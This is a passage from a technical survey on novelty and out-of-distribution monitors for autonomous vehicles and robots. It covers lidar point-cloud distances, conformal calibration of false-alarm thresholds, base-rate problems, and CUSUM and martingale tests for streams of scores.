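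Neural networks trained to map ordinary signatures close to one point reached 0.83 without any special geometry. Adding a few labelled signatures of one other helicopter type, equal to 1% of the training set, raised this to 0.94. The simulation contains no clutter from weather or terrain, so real signatures would probably be harder to separate.

### Distances between point clouds

A lidar times reflected laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates each. The order of the points carries no meaning, but the Euclidean distance between two lists depends on it. For example, the list (0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0) and its reverse are 14.1 apart, although they describe the same cloud. Clouds also differ in size, because some pulses never return to the sensor.

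Three standard distances avoid the problem. For clouds A and B, let d(a, B) be the distance from point a to the closest point of B. The Chamfer distance averages these in both directions:

C(A, B) = mean over a of d(a, B) + mean over b of d(b, A).

The Hausdorff distance takes the largest instead:

H(A, B) = max[max over a of d(a, B), max over b of d(b, A)].

The earth mover's distance pairs every point of A with a different point of B so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. (For clouds of different sizes, it splits points into fractions.)

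Suppose a lidar 1.8 metres above the road records 100,000 points per frame. In one new frame, a stray reflection appears 50 metres from any other point. In another, a child one metre tall stands 20 metres ahead and reflects about 30 pulses. The table gives rough distances between each of these frames and a stored frame of the empty road, ignoring measurement noise.

| Distance | Stray point | Child |
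|---|---|---|
| Chamfer | 0.5 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Hausdorff | 50 m | 1 m |
| Earth mover's | 0.5 mm | 3 mm |

Chamfer distance gives one stray point more weight than the child, and many programs square the distances first, which makes the gap far wider. Hausdorff distance depends entirely on the stray point. Earth mover's distance ranks the child above the stray point because its pairing includes the full displacement of the 30 pulses, which would otherwise have hit the road an average of about nine metres further on. But the time needed to compute an exact pairing grows roughly with the cube of the number of points, which makes it too slow for clouds of this size at ten frames a second.

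Capping each nearest-point distance at one metre would reduce the stray point's effect on the Chamfer distance to 0.01 millimetres and leave the child's effect almost unchanged. The cap wouldn't help with large ordinary objects. A parked car absent from the stored frame might reflect 2,000 pulses, which would add about 70 times as much to the distance as the child.

Point density also falls with range. The same child would reflect about seven pulses at 40 metres and three at 60, so averages over points mostly describe nearby surfaces. If neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, their rings of points on the road are 0.4 metres apart at a range of 10 metres and about 10 metres apart at 50. Light braking that tips the car forward by 0.2 degrees moves the ring at 50 metres by about five metres. The empty road seen while braking is then further from the stored frame in Hausdorff distance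 than the road with the child on it, much like the shifted road in the pixel comparison.

An engineer could thin out the nearby points or divide each distance by the usual spacing between points at that range. They could also restore a fixed order by putting the data in a fixed grid, such as one with a cell for each beam direction that holds the measured range.

Most lidar researchers avoid comparing point clouds directly. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list the distances in common use, all of which compare vectors or class probabilities. Researchers typically run a network that draws boxes around objects, then apply an existing score to each box's features. Li and colleagues criticise this work for overlooking how sparse outdoor point clouds are and how often objects hide one another. They also observe that object detectors tend to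 treat unknown objects as background, and a monitor that scores only the boxes can't flag an object without a box.

The review found no dedicated benchmark for outdoor lidar. Some researchers insert simulated objects into real scans, but if an inserted object has the wrong point density for its range, a detector can identify it by that density. Others object that inserted objects also lack the natural gaps that appear where something else blocks the view. Results on such scans may be too optimistic, as with objects inserted into camera images.

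### One distance for two sensors

Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, built a monitor that compares frames directly. It picks representative training frames, called memories, so that every training frame lies close to one of them, and scores a new frame by its distance to the closest memory. For camera images the distance comes from structural similarity, which compares two images window by window:

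S = [(2m₁m₂ + c₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)] · [(2s₁₂ + c₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + c₂)],

where m₁ and m₂ are the average pixel values in the window, s₁² and s₂² the variances, s₁₂ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants. Yang and colleagues use a modified version that obeys the triangle inequality, so the monitor can rule out some memories without computing their distances.

They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA on an emergency braking system trained only with cars ahead, in daylight and light rain. With 141 memories chosen from about 2,000 images, the monitor raised no alarms on 26 ordinary drives and detected all 74 drives in heavy rain. It also detected all 27 drives in each of four other conditions: night, fog, snow, and a bicycle ahead, which the braking system misjudged and hit. However, the same views recur almost exactly in a simulator. Structural similarity compares matching positions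 in two images, so small changes in a real camera's viewpoint would require many more memories.

For lidar, Yang and colleagues used a model racing car that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along up to 1,081 directions in a plane. Because the directions have a fixed order, they could repeat the row of measurements to form an image and keep using structural similarity, without needing a point-cloud distance. The values are now in metres instead of brightness. Apart from c₁, the first factor depends only on the ratio m₁/m₂, so a wall at 0.6 metres instead of 1 changes it as much as a wall at 3 metres instead of 5. That may suit a car that has to avoid nearby walls, but the formula was designed for human judgments of image quality.

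The car's controller was trained in a simulation without reflective surfaces. On the real track, shiny walls made some obstacles disappear from the scan, and 55 of 236 test runs ended in a crash. At one setting, the monitor raised an alarm before 75% of the crashes, and 18% of its alarms were false, meaning that the run didn't end in a crash. At a more sensitive setting, it raised an alarm before 91% of the crashes, but 41% of its alarms were false. Two detectors based on variational autoencoders had false alarm shares of 77% and 76%, about the same as raising an alarm on every run, which would give 77%.

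Yang and colleagues' *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an earlier version, which used 21 directions and estimated density from the memories. It predicted 82% of the crashes with 23% false alarms. Neither version was tested with a lidar distance other than structural similarity, so the results don't establish that it is the best choice.

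### Combining scores in different units

A car with several sensors gets several scores, each in its own units. If the scores are simply added, the one whose values vary most has the most influence, as brightness did in Euclidean distance. HOOD still adds the reconstruction errors of its two kinds of map without rescaling them.

Subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation removes the units, but the scores' distributions can still have different shapes. If the camera score follows a Gaussian distribution and the radar score an exponential one, a limit of three standard deviations above average produces about 14 times as many false alarms from the radar as from the camera.

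Using ranks instead of raw scores avoids this problem. As in conformal calibration, the monitor computes a p-value for each sensor, which is roughly the share of held-out ordinary frames that score at least as high as the current frame. Converting the final scores to decibels doesn't change the p-values, but converting the radar map before computing the scores can. Ranks discard the size of extreme scores. With 1,000 held-out frames, every score above the highest of theirs gets the same p-value, about 0.001.

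The p-values then need combining. The smallest-value rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of sensors. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and converts the total back into a single p-value. Suppose a combined value below 0.02 raises an alarm. If three sensors give 0.004, 0.5 and 0.6, the smallest-value rule gives 0.012 and Fisher's method gives 0.036, so only the smallest-value rule raises an alarm. If all three sensors give 0.08, the results are 0.24 and 0.019, and only Fisher's method raises one. The smallest-value rule, like separate thresholds, would suit a plank that only the lidar detects, while Fisher's method, like summed scores, would suit light snow.

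Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent on ordinary frames, but ordinary drizzle can raise the camera and lidar scores together. P-values from consecutive frames of one sensor are also dependent, so Yang and colleagues combine them with a weighted harmonic mean, which tolerates dependence. The same calculation could combine p-values from different sensors, though they didn't test that.

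No rule for combining separate scores can detect a conflict between sensors. A camera image of an empty road is ordinary, and so is a lidar scan with an obstacle 20 metres ahead. If both arrive at the same moment, one of the sensors is wrong, but both scores are low. Detecting the conflict requires features computed from both sensors together. Li and colleagues describe M3DM, a detector for factory parts that fuses features from colour images and 3D scans, then combines evidence from several stores. On a road, a monitor would have to store each image with the scan from the same moment.

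## What does a threshold on a novelty score guarantee?

A threshold can guarantee a limit on false alarms even if the score is useless for detecting novelty. To set the threshold, an engineer usually scores ordinary frames that were kept out of both training and the store, then picks a high quantile of those scores, such as the value that 99% of them don't exceed. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes this rule. With the 95% quantile, the rule gives the threshold used to compute FPR95.

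The frames used to set the threshold have to be held out from training because a monitor usually gives its own training frames novelty scores that are too low. With nearest-neighbour distance, every stored frame is at distance zero from itself, so a threshold computed from stored frames would be zero and almost every new frame would raise an alarm.

With few held-out frames, a threshold set at the plain quantile is also slightly too low. Suppose an engineer has 30 held-out frames, wants 5% false alarms, and sets the threshold at the 29th-lowest score. A new ordinary frame is equally likely to take any of the 31 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold if it takes one of the top two, so the false-alarm rate is 2/31, or 6.5%. Using the highest of the 30 scores as the threshold lowers the rate to 1/31, or 3.2%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures in robots, uses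 the plain quantile with a few tens of demonstrations and states that its nominal rate is only indicative.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration builds the ranking argument into the method. Yang and colleagues use it in their camera and lidar monitor. They first split the normal data into a training set and a calibration set. They build the monitor from the training set alone, then compute a score for each of the n calibration frames. When a new frame arrives with score s, its p-value is

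p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level α. If six of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, p is (6 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.007, so the monitor raises an alarm at α = 1%.

The proof works whatever the score measures and assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n calibration frames and the new frame is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but successive frames of a video are not independent, so frames from a continuous stream may not be exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking. With n = 999, p is at most 0.01 only if the new score is among the top 10 of 1,000, which happens exactly 1% of the time. Ties can only raise p, so they make false alarms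 rarer.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new frame outscores every calibration frame. A 1% level therefore requires at least 99 calibration frames. With 50, the smallest p-value is about 0.02, so the monitor would never raise an alarm at 1%, however strange the frame. Some versions, including the one in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* by Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, don't add 1 to the numerator and denominator. A frame that outscores all 50 calibration frames then gets a p-value of zero and sets off an alarm at any level. But one ordinary frame in 51 outscores them all by chance, so the real false-alarm rate can't go below about 2%.

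### The luck of the calibration set

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, but a car uses only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that some engineers will have an unlucky set, and their false-alarm rate will always be too high. If scores have no ties, the actual rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration frames, α is the target rate, and ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 frames and a 1% target, about one engineer in 20 gets an actual rate above 3%. With 999 frames, 90% of engineers get between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

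In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024), Novello, Dalmau and Andeol checked this on 530,000 images of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measured the false-alarm rate that each set gave on the remaining images. At a 10% level, the rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the Beta distribution predicts.

An engineer who wants more than an average false-alarm rate can ask for 95% confidence that the actual rate is at most 1%. Suppose the threshold is the highest of m calibration scores. The actual rate exceeds 1% only if all m scores fell below the level that 1% of ordinary frames exceed, which has probability 0.99^m. This probability drops below 5% at m = 299, the minimum that Deng (2026) gives in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly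 detection*. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 frames. Deng counts independent frames, so 300 consecutive frames from a 30-second video would not be enough.

### The same false alarms, different detections

A threshold calibrated at 1% gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary frames, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect novel ones. A monitor that ignores the camera and gives each frame a random score would meet the same false alarm rate and detect only 1% of novel frames. A score can do even worse than that, like the density score that never flags a covered lens.

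Deng's experiments show how much detection can vary between real detectors with the same calibration. Deng set thresholds for three detectors of manufacturing defects, aiming for at most 10% false alarms with 95% confidence. The table gives the results for one of three imaging methods, averaged over three random splits of the data. The last column covers small point defects.

| Detector | False alarms | Defects detected |
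|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features, cosine distance | 5.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet features, nearest neighbour | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| WideResNet features, Mahalanobis distance | 4.8% | 8.9% |

All three kept false alarms within the guaranteed limit, but the Mahalanobis detector flagged defects at less than twice the rate at which it flagged good parts. Detection also depends on the type of anomaly. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues trained a monitor on black-and-white handwritten digits and got an AUROC of almost 1 for digits on coloured backgrounds. In their tests with classes absent from training, the same method's AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94.

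*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) makes the same distinction for a detector that learns a model of the normal data. A poorer model should miss more novel inputs, but calibration keeps the false-alarm rate the same. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a correct false-alarm rate that the features are good.

Calibration can limit missed detections instead, if the engineer has examples of what the monitor must detect. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) sets thresholds on embedding distances this way, using recordings with a label for every moment. For example, an engineer could score 99 frames with a child on the road and set the threshold at the lowest of those scores. The monitor would then have at most a 1% chance of missing a child in a new frame, provided that frame comes from the same source as the 99. How often the monitor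 also flags empty roads depends on the quality of the score. With random scores, it would flag about 99% of them.

### When two calibrated monitors disagree

Two monitors can both have a 1% false-alarm rate and flag different frames. Out of 1,000,000 ordinary frames, each flags 10,000. If their false alarms are independent, only 100 frames (0.01%) are flagged by both monitors, and 19,900 (1.99%) are flagged by at least one. Nearly every flagged frame is then flagged by only one of the two, although neither monitor is faulty. The two percentages would both be 1% if the monitors always flagged the same ordinary frames, and 0% and 2% if they never flagged the same one.

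This matters when a system combines alarms. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) includes a filter that accepts an input only if three detectors, each calibrated at 5%, all accept it. The 5% guarantee holds for each detector but not for the three together. If their false alarms were independent, the filter would reject 14.3% of ordinary inputs. The smallest-value rule, which in effect calibrates each detector at a third of 5%, would keep the combined false-alarm rate to at most 5%. Raising an alarm only when all the detectors agree also reduces false alarms, but it misses every novelty that only one of them can detect.

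A single monitor's false alarms may occur mostly in one kind of scene. If tunnels make up 5% of ordinary driving and all the false alarms occur there, an overall false alarm rate of 1% means the monitor flags 20% of tunnel frames. An engineer can calibrate a separate threshold for tunnels, which gives them their own 1% guarantee but requires at least 99 tunnel frames for calibration.

### What a distance of 12.4 means

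A raw distance such as 12.4 has no meaning outside the feature space and distance function that produced it. In the earlier example with a ball and a dark road, about a fifth of ordinary frames are more than 12.4 from the mean in Euclidean distance, but almost none are that far in Mahalanobis distance.

A p-value is easier to interpret because it has the same meaning for any score. A p-value of 0.004 means that, on average over calibration sets, at most 0.4% of ordinary frames would rank that high. Novello and colleagues therefore recommend using p-values to compare scores.

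Retraining the encoder can make an old threshold useless even if the car drives as before. Suppose every embedding in the new network is doubled and the next layer's weights are halved. The network's output is unchanged, but every Euclidean distance in the feature space doubles. An ordinary frame that used to score 7 now scores 14, so a threshold of 12.4 flags it. The ranking of frames hasn't changed, so recalibration restores every frame's old p-value.

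A genuinely different encoder also changes the ranking of frames. The same frame might have a p-value of 0.004 with one encoder and 0.6 with another. The engineer can keep the 1% level after an encoder update but has to compute a new threshold. This is easy if the developers have kept the calibration frames, because they can run them through the new encoder. If they have kept only the old scores, they need new frames.

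### New cameras and changing conditions

When a camera or lens is replaced, the old calibration frames no longer represent what the monitor will receive. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) tested detectors of tampering with surveillance cameras in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*. A neural network trained on one camera detected 89% of tampered frames from later days at a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. On a second camera, it detected none at any threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Thresholds set on the first camera were too strict for the second, and thresholds set on the second could push false alarms above the limit on the first.

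Some scores do transfer between locations. Ma and colleagues applied a simple rule to another set of images from two locations. The rule flags an image that has lost texture and changed moderately in brightness. It flagged at most 0.9% of normal images, even when its reference images came from the other location, but it detected only 6.5% to 20% of the tampered images.

Recalibrating on the new camera restores the false-alarm guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily restore detection. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) stored normal frames from one surveillance dataset and scored test frames by their distance to the nearest stored ones. The AUROC, averaged over four encoders, was 0.704 on the same dataset and 0.499 on others. Mahalanobis distance did no better on new scenes. A new threshold can't fix scores that rank unusual frames no higher than ordinary ones,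 so the engineer would also need to store frames from the new scene.

Conditions can also change when the camera stays the same. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) altered the brightness and zoom of product images. Under the strongest changes, two detectors gave most defect-free images higher scores than the median defective image had received under the original conditions. The paper suggests tracking the lighting and camera position and using a separate threshold for each condition.

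Changing the calibration set changes which frames count as ordinary. Suppose 2% of the calibration frames show fog, and all of them score higher than the rest. The threshold for 1% false alarms then falls in the middle of the fog scores, so the monitor accepts about half of foggy frames. Accepting them is correct if the car is meant to drive in fog, but a mistake if the foggy calibration frames were included by accident.

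The same thing can happen automatically when a monitor keeps updating its reference from the frames it receives. Ma and colleagues tested detectors with the lens covered for a long time. A detector that updated its reference from every frame gradually began to classify the covered view as normal, while one that updated only from clean frames continued to raise an alarm.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tries to update a threshold without labels by estimating what fraction of recent frames are novel. About half of ordinary frames should have p-values above 0.5. If only 45% of recent frames do, the method estimates that 10% are novel. It allows for these frames when it sets the new threshold. Its guarantee can fail if many novel frames have scores typical of ordinary ones.

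### Rare events and false alarms

Even a valid 1% false-alarm rate can mean that nearly every alarm is false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 frames are novel, and a monitor detects 90% of them with 1% false alarms. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. In general, the share of true alarms is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of frames that are novel, T the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate.

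Stefan Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred. Škvára (2023) reports in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that experts tolerate false-alarm rates of one in 10,000 or lower for antivirus software.

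For half the alarms in the example to be true, the monitor could raise only 90 false ones, or about one per 11,100 ordinary frames. Conformal calibration at that level needs at least about 11,100 frames, and about 33,000 independent ones for 95% confidence. The features must also be good enough that 90% of novel frames still score above the much higher threshold, which no calibration can ensure.

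For recorded data, an engineer can directly control the share of flags that are false alarms. Bates and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of m frames and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m. The engineer flags the k frames with the smallest p-values, and on average at most a share α of the flags is false. With a million frames, α = 10% and 100 flags, the p-values of the flagged frames must be 0.00001 or less, which requires about 100,000 calibration frames. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends this approach with bounds that hold for every threshold at once. Benjamini-Hochberg needs the p-values of the whole batch, so a moving car can't use it to judge each frame as it arrives.

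### Why AUROC and FPR95 hide the problem

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare novel frames are, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, so it can't show what share of alarms will be true. Measures based on that share do depend on rarity, but only on how rare novel frames are in the test. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one novel example for every five ordinary ones. In such a test, 95% of the alarms from the monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms would be true, compared with 0.9% in the million frames.

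Rare events also require a very high threshold, where two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently. Suppose one monitor's ordinary scores follow a standard Gaussian and its novel scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.33. Its AUROC is 0.95, but it detects only 50% of novel frames at a 1% false-alarm rate and 8% at 0.01%. A second monitor might score 90% of novel frames above every ordinary frame and the other 10% no differently from ordinary frames. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it detects at least 90% of novel frames at either false-alarm rate.

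Deng saw a similar gap in practice. With DINOv2 features and another of the imaging methods, the AUROC averaged 0.974 and varied by about 0.006 across three splits of the data, but the share of point defects detected at the calibrated threshold ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

At the threshold used for FPR95, even a perfect score of zero would mean 100 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones in the million frames. Novello and colleagues define FPR95 the opposite way, as the share of ordinary frames flagged when the threshold detects 95% of novel ones. This is closer to what an operator needs because it is a false-alarm rate, but fixing the detection rate at 95% may produce far too many false alarms. For a monitor of rare events, the more useful measure is the detection rate at the highest false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

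## When should a continuous stream of scores trigger an intervention?

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per frame flags 5,400 normal frames in an hour of ordinary driving, and one with a 1% rate flags 1,080. To flag only one normal frame an hour, a monitor needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 108,000. Conformal calibration at that level needs at least 107,999 held-out frames. An hour of video contains enough frames, but they give far less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

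### Frames that repeat each other

Successive frames show nearly the same scene and get nearly the same score, so flagged frames cluster together, although their average number stays the same. Suppose a monitor running at 30 frames per second flags 1% of ordinary frames, or 1,080 an hour, and 95% of those are immediately followed by another flagged frame. The flags then come in runs of 20 on average, which makes 54 separate alarms an hour, each lasting about two-thirds of a second. One drive may have no alarms, while another, through a long tunnel, has thousands of flagged frames.

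Dependence between scores also makes a calibration recording less informative. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation fades geometrically as frames get further apart, the average score over an hour of video is only about as precise as an average over 540 independent frames.

Conformal guarantees require exchangeable data, and the frames of a video are not exchangeable, because a shuffled video looks nothing like the original. A single new frame can still be exchangeable with the calibration frames, for example if the engineer calibrates on one random frame from each of many drives and the new frame is a random one from another drive. But a car scores every frame in sequence, and a rule that combines those scores as if they were independent counts the same evidence many times.

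Overlapping windows make this worse. A radar monitor that sums the last 200 maps, as HOOD does, reuses 199 of them in its next score. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured the effect of such overlap on simulated forecasting errors. Each score covered 96 time steps, and under exchangeability no more than about 3 of 60 runs should have raised a false alarm. Only 2 or 3 did when every score used fresh noise, but 58 or 59 did when consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 steps. Keeping only every 96th score restored the guarantee, because those scores shared no noise. The same spacing may not be enough on a road, where frames 96 apart are three seconds apart and may still show the same tunnel.

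Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran a similar test on forecasts of real data, including weather, electricity use and traffic. The test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable artificial scores, but in all 135 runs on unaltered real data. Some of those alarms may reflect real changes, since weather and traffic drift. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who relies on such a guarantee also report how many alarms the monitor raises on clean data.

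### Smoothing and persistence

The simplest remedy is to apply the threshold to the average of the last N scores. If the scores are independent, averaging 30 frames cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 5.5, which makes a lasting shift easier to detect. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.99, it cuts the standard deviation by only about 5%. Averaging smooths out flicker between frames, but an ordinary disturbance that lasts longer than the window can still push the average over the threshold.

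Another remedy is to require k flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, three in a row at a 1% rate would give about one false alarm every nine hours. But in the example with runs averaging 20 frames, 49 of the 54 runs last at least three frames. Reducing false alarms to one an hour takes about 79 consecutive frames, or 2.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 37 metres. The count also restarts after any unflagged frame, so an obstacle flagged only intermittently might never trigger the intervention.

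### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, doesn't discard a moderately high score just because it falls below a threshold. Let f be the density of novelty scores in normal periods and g their density in novel ones. After each new score s_t, the monitor updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[g(s_t)/f(s_t)]).

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total S_t, starting from S_0 = 0. Scores that are more probable in novel periods than in normal ones raise the total, and scores that are less probable lower it, but never below zero. The test raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit b.

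Suppose the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 in normal periods and 1 in novel ones. The log-likelihood ratio for a score s_t is then s_t − 0.5. Adding these ratios frame by frame, and resetting the total to 0 whenever it would become negative, turns scores of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 2.1 and 1.7 into totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.9 and 4.1. With an alarm threshold of b = 4, the total triggers an alarm at the fifth frame, although none of the five scores reaches 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on single frames.

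*Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) traces the method to work by Page in the 1950s. It also cites Moustakides's 1986 proof that, for a given average time to a false alarm, no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proof assumes independent observations and known f and g. Under those conditions, setting b = ln γ keeps the average time to a false alarm at γ frames or more, so b = 11.6 keeps it at an hour or more.

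An engineer rarely knows g. *Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) describes a version that assumes novel scores follow the distribution of normal scores shifted up by κ, the smallest shift worth detecting. If the real shift is η and the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, each novel frame changes the total by κη − κ²/2 on average. A κ that is too small only slows detection. If κ is more than twice η, the average change is negative and the monitor may practically never detect the shift.

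Guo and Su monitored the errors of networks that predict where other road users will go, and found that the errors alternate between a low and a high mode even in ordinary traffic. The high mode's weight ranged from 5.9% to 42.3%, depending on the network and the dataset, and on highways a mode could last a long time. A spell of high but ordinary scores raises the CUSUM total just as the start of a novel period would. If a tunnel raised the novelty score by one standard deviation, the total in the Gaussian example would reach 11.6 after about 23 frames.

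Guo and Su's later method, in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026), compares blocks of consecutive prediction errors with the patterns in the training data, so it treats routine switching between modes as normal. On nuScenes, an urban driving dataset, the better of two single-frame scores had an AUROC of 0.69, a Gaussian CUSUM had 0.76 and the new method had 0.89. At the FPR95 threshold, the new method still missed 31% of the unusual cases. A prediction error also can't be computed until the other vehicles have moved, a delay that an input novelty score doesn't have.

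### How fast can any rule be?

A stricter limit on false alarms means a longer wait. Khalili, Bardey and Smyth (2026), in *STREAM-OOD*, state the lower bound

average delay ≥ log(1/e) / D,

where e is the false-alarm probability and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the novel scores from the normal ones, the average of ln[g(s)/f(s)] over novel scores. The bound holds in the limit of small e. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, interprets D as the average evidence that each new observation supplies and the logarithm as the evidence required before an alarm.

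For Gaussian scores that shift by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. The table applies the formula at 30 frames a second.

| Shift in the score | D | Delay at e = 1% | Delay at e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 147 frames (4.9 s) | 295 frames (9.8 s) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 frames (0.3 s) | 18 frames (0.6 s) |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1 frame | 2 frames |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer doubles the detection delay, while a shift one quarter as large multiplies it by 16. An engineer can therefore often shorten the delay more by improving the score than by loosening the threshold.

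D depends on the features and the distance function. In the earlier example, brightness has a standard deviation of 10 and the presence of a small object has a standard deviation of 1. If a change raises the object feature by 1, a score that uses only that feature shifts by one standard deviation, and the bound at e = 1% is 9 frames. A score that adds the two features without rescaling them shifts by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the bound is about 930 frames, or 31 seconds. If the encoder discards the object, D is zero and no stopping rule can detect the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that reducing a frame to a score can decrease the separation between normal and novel data but never increase it. The likelihood ratio between novel and normal frames preserves all the separation, but computing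 it requires knowing what the novel frames look like.

Frames supply less evidence when their scores depend on one another. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) replaces D with the rate at which new information arrives. With a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring scores, a lasting shift of one standard deviation supplies about 0.0025 units of evidence per frame instead of 0.5, so detection takes about a minute instead of 9 frames. That figure applies to a gradual onset; a sudden jump is easier to detect because smooth scores rarely jump.

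*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that if e limits the chance of any false alarm during T frames, the required evidence also includes a log T term. For a 1% chance over one hour, this term raises the required evidence from 4.6 to about 16.2.

A vehicle can use different limits for different responses. In the Gaussian example, it could begin to slow down when the CUSUM total reaches 4.6, after about 9 novel frames, and hand over control at 11.6, after about 23. The lower limit would cause more false alarms, so slowing down has to be safe even when the alarm is false. Otherwise the response can do harm, as it did in Han and Qu's system. Each alarm made their forecasting filter adapt more aggressively, and repeated alarms during one disturbance in the weather data kept that response active. With one forecasting model, the error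 at the worst moment was about 12 times that of the same filter without the monitor.

### Betting against normality

CUSUM needs f and at least a guess at g. A martingale test needs only conformal p-values, the ranks of new scores among calibration scores. It works like a series of bets that the stream is not normal. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and, after each frame, multiplies it by

ε · p^(ε−1),

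where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If p is uniformly distributed, as it should be on normal frames, this factor averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that capital from fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the stream runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses this limit as its example.

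Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used martingales because raising an alarm on any single small p-value made the monitor too sensitive. They averaged the capital over all values of ε so they didn't have to choose one. In a driving simulator, their monitor for an emergency braking system detected heavy rain in less than a second, with very few false alarms.

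Repeated frames undermine this test as well. Three frames with p = 0.01 raise the capital from 1 to 125, enough for an alarm. Three independent ordinary frames would all have p-values this low about once in a million tries, but when the frames are nearly identical, the second and third almost always score like the first. A single odd but ordinary view can therefore trigger an alarm within a tenth of a second.

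Reusing a fixed calibration set causes another problem. Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair given everything before it, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does not prove this for its monitor, which reuses one set. If an unlucky set makes p-values slightly too small, the capital can grow a little on every frame. The paper therefore treats its false-alarm limit as nominal and checks it by experiment.

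Capital also shrinks during long normal periods. With ε = 0.5, the logarithm of the capital falls by 0.19 per normal frame on average, or nearly 21,000 over an hour. If every novel frame then had a p-value of 0.01, recovering the loss would take about seven minutes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that a standard martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to how long the stream was normal. Their method starts a new series of bets at every frame and combines them, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In a simulation with late changes and independent observations, their method detected the change up to about 350 times faster.

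They also distinguish monitors that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm from monitors that guarantee a long average time before the first one. The second kind suits a car that is in service for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm. The average can be long even if the first false alarm often comes early, so their version also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m frames to at most m/γ, where γ is the guaranteed average time in frames. If γ is set to 30 hours of driving, the chance of a false alarm in the first hour is at most one in 30.

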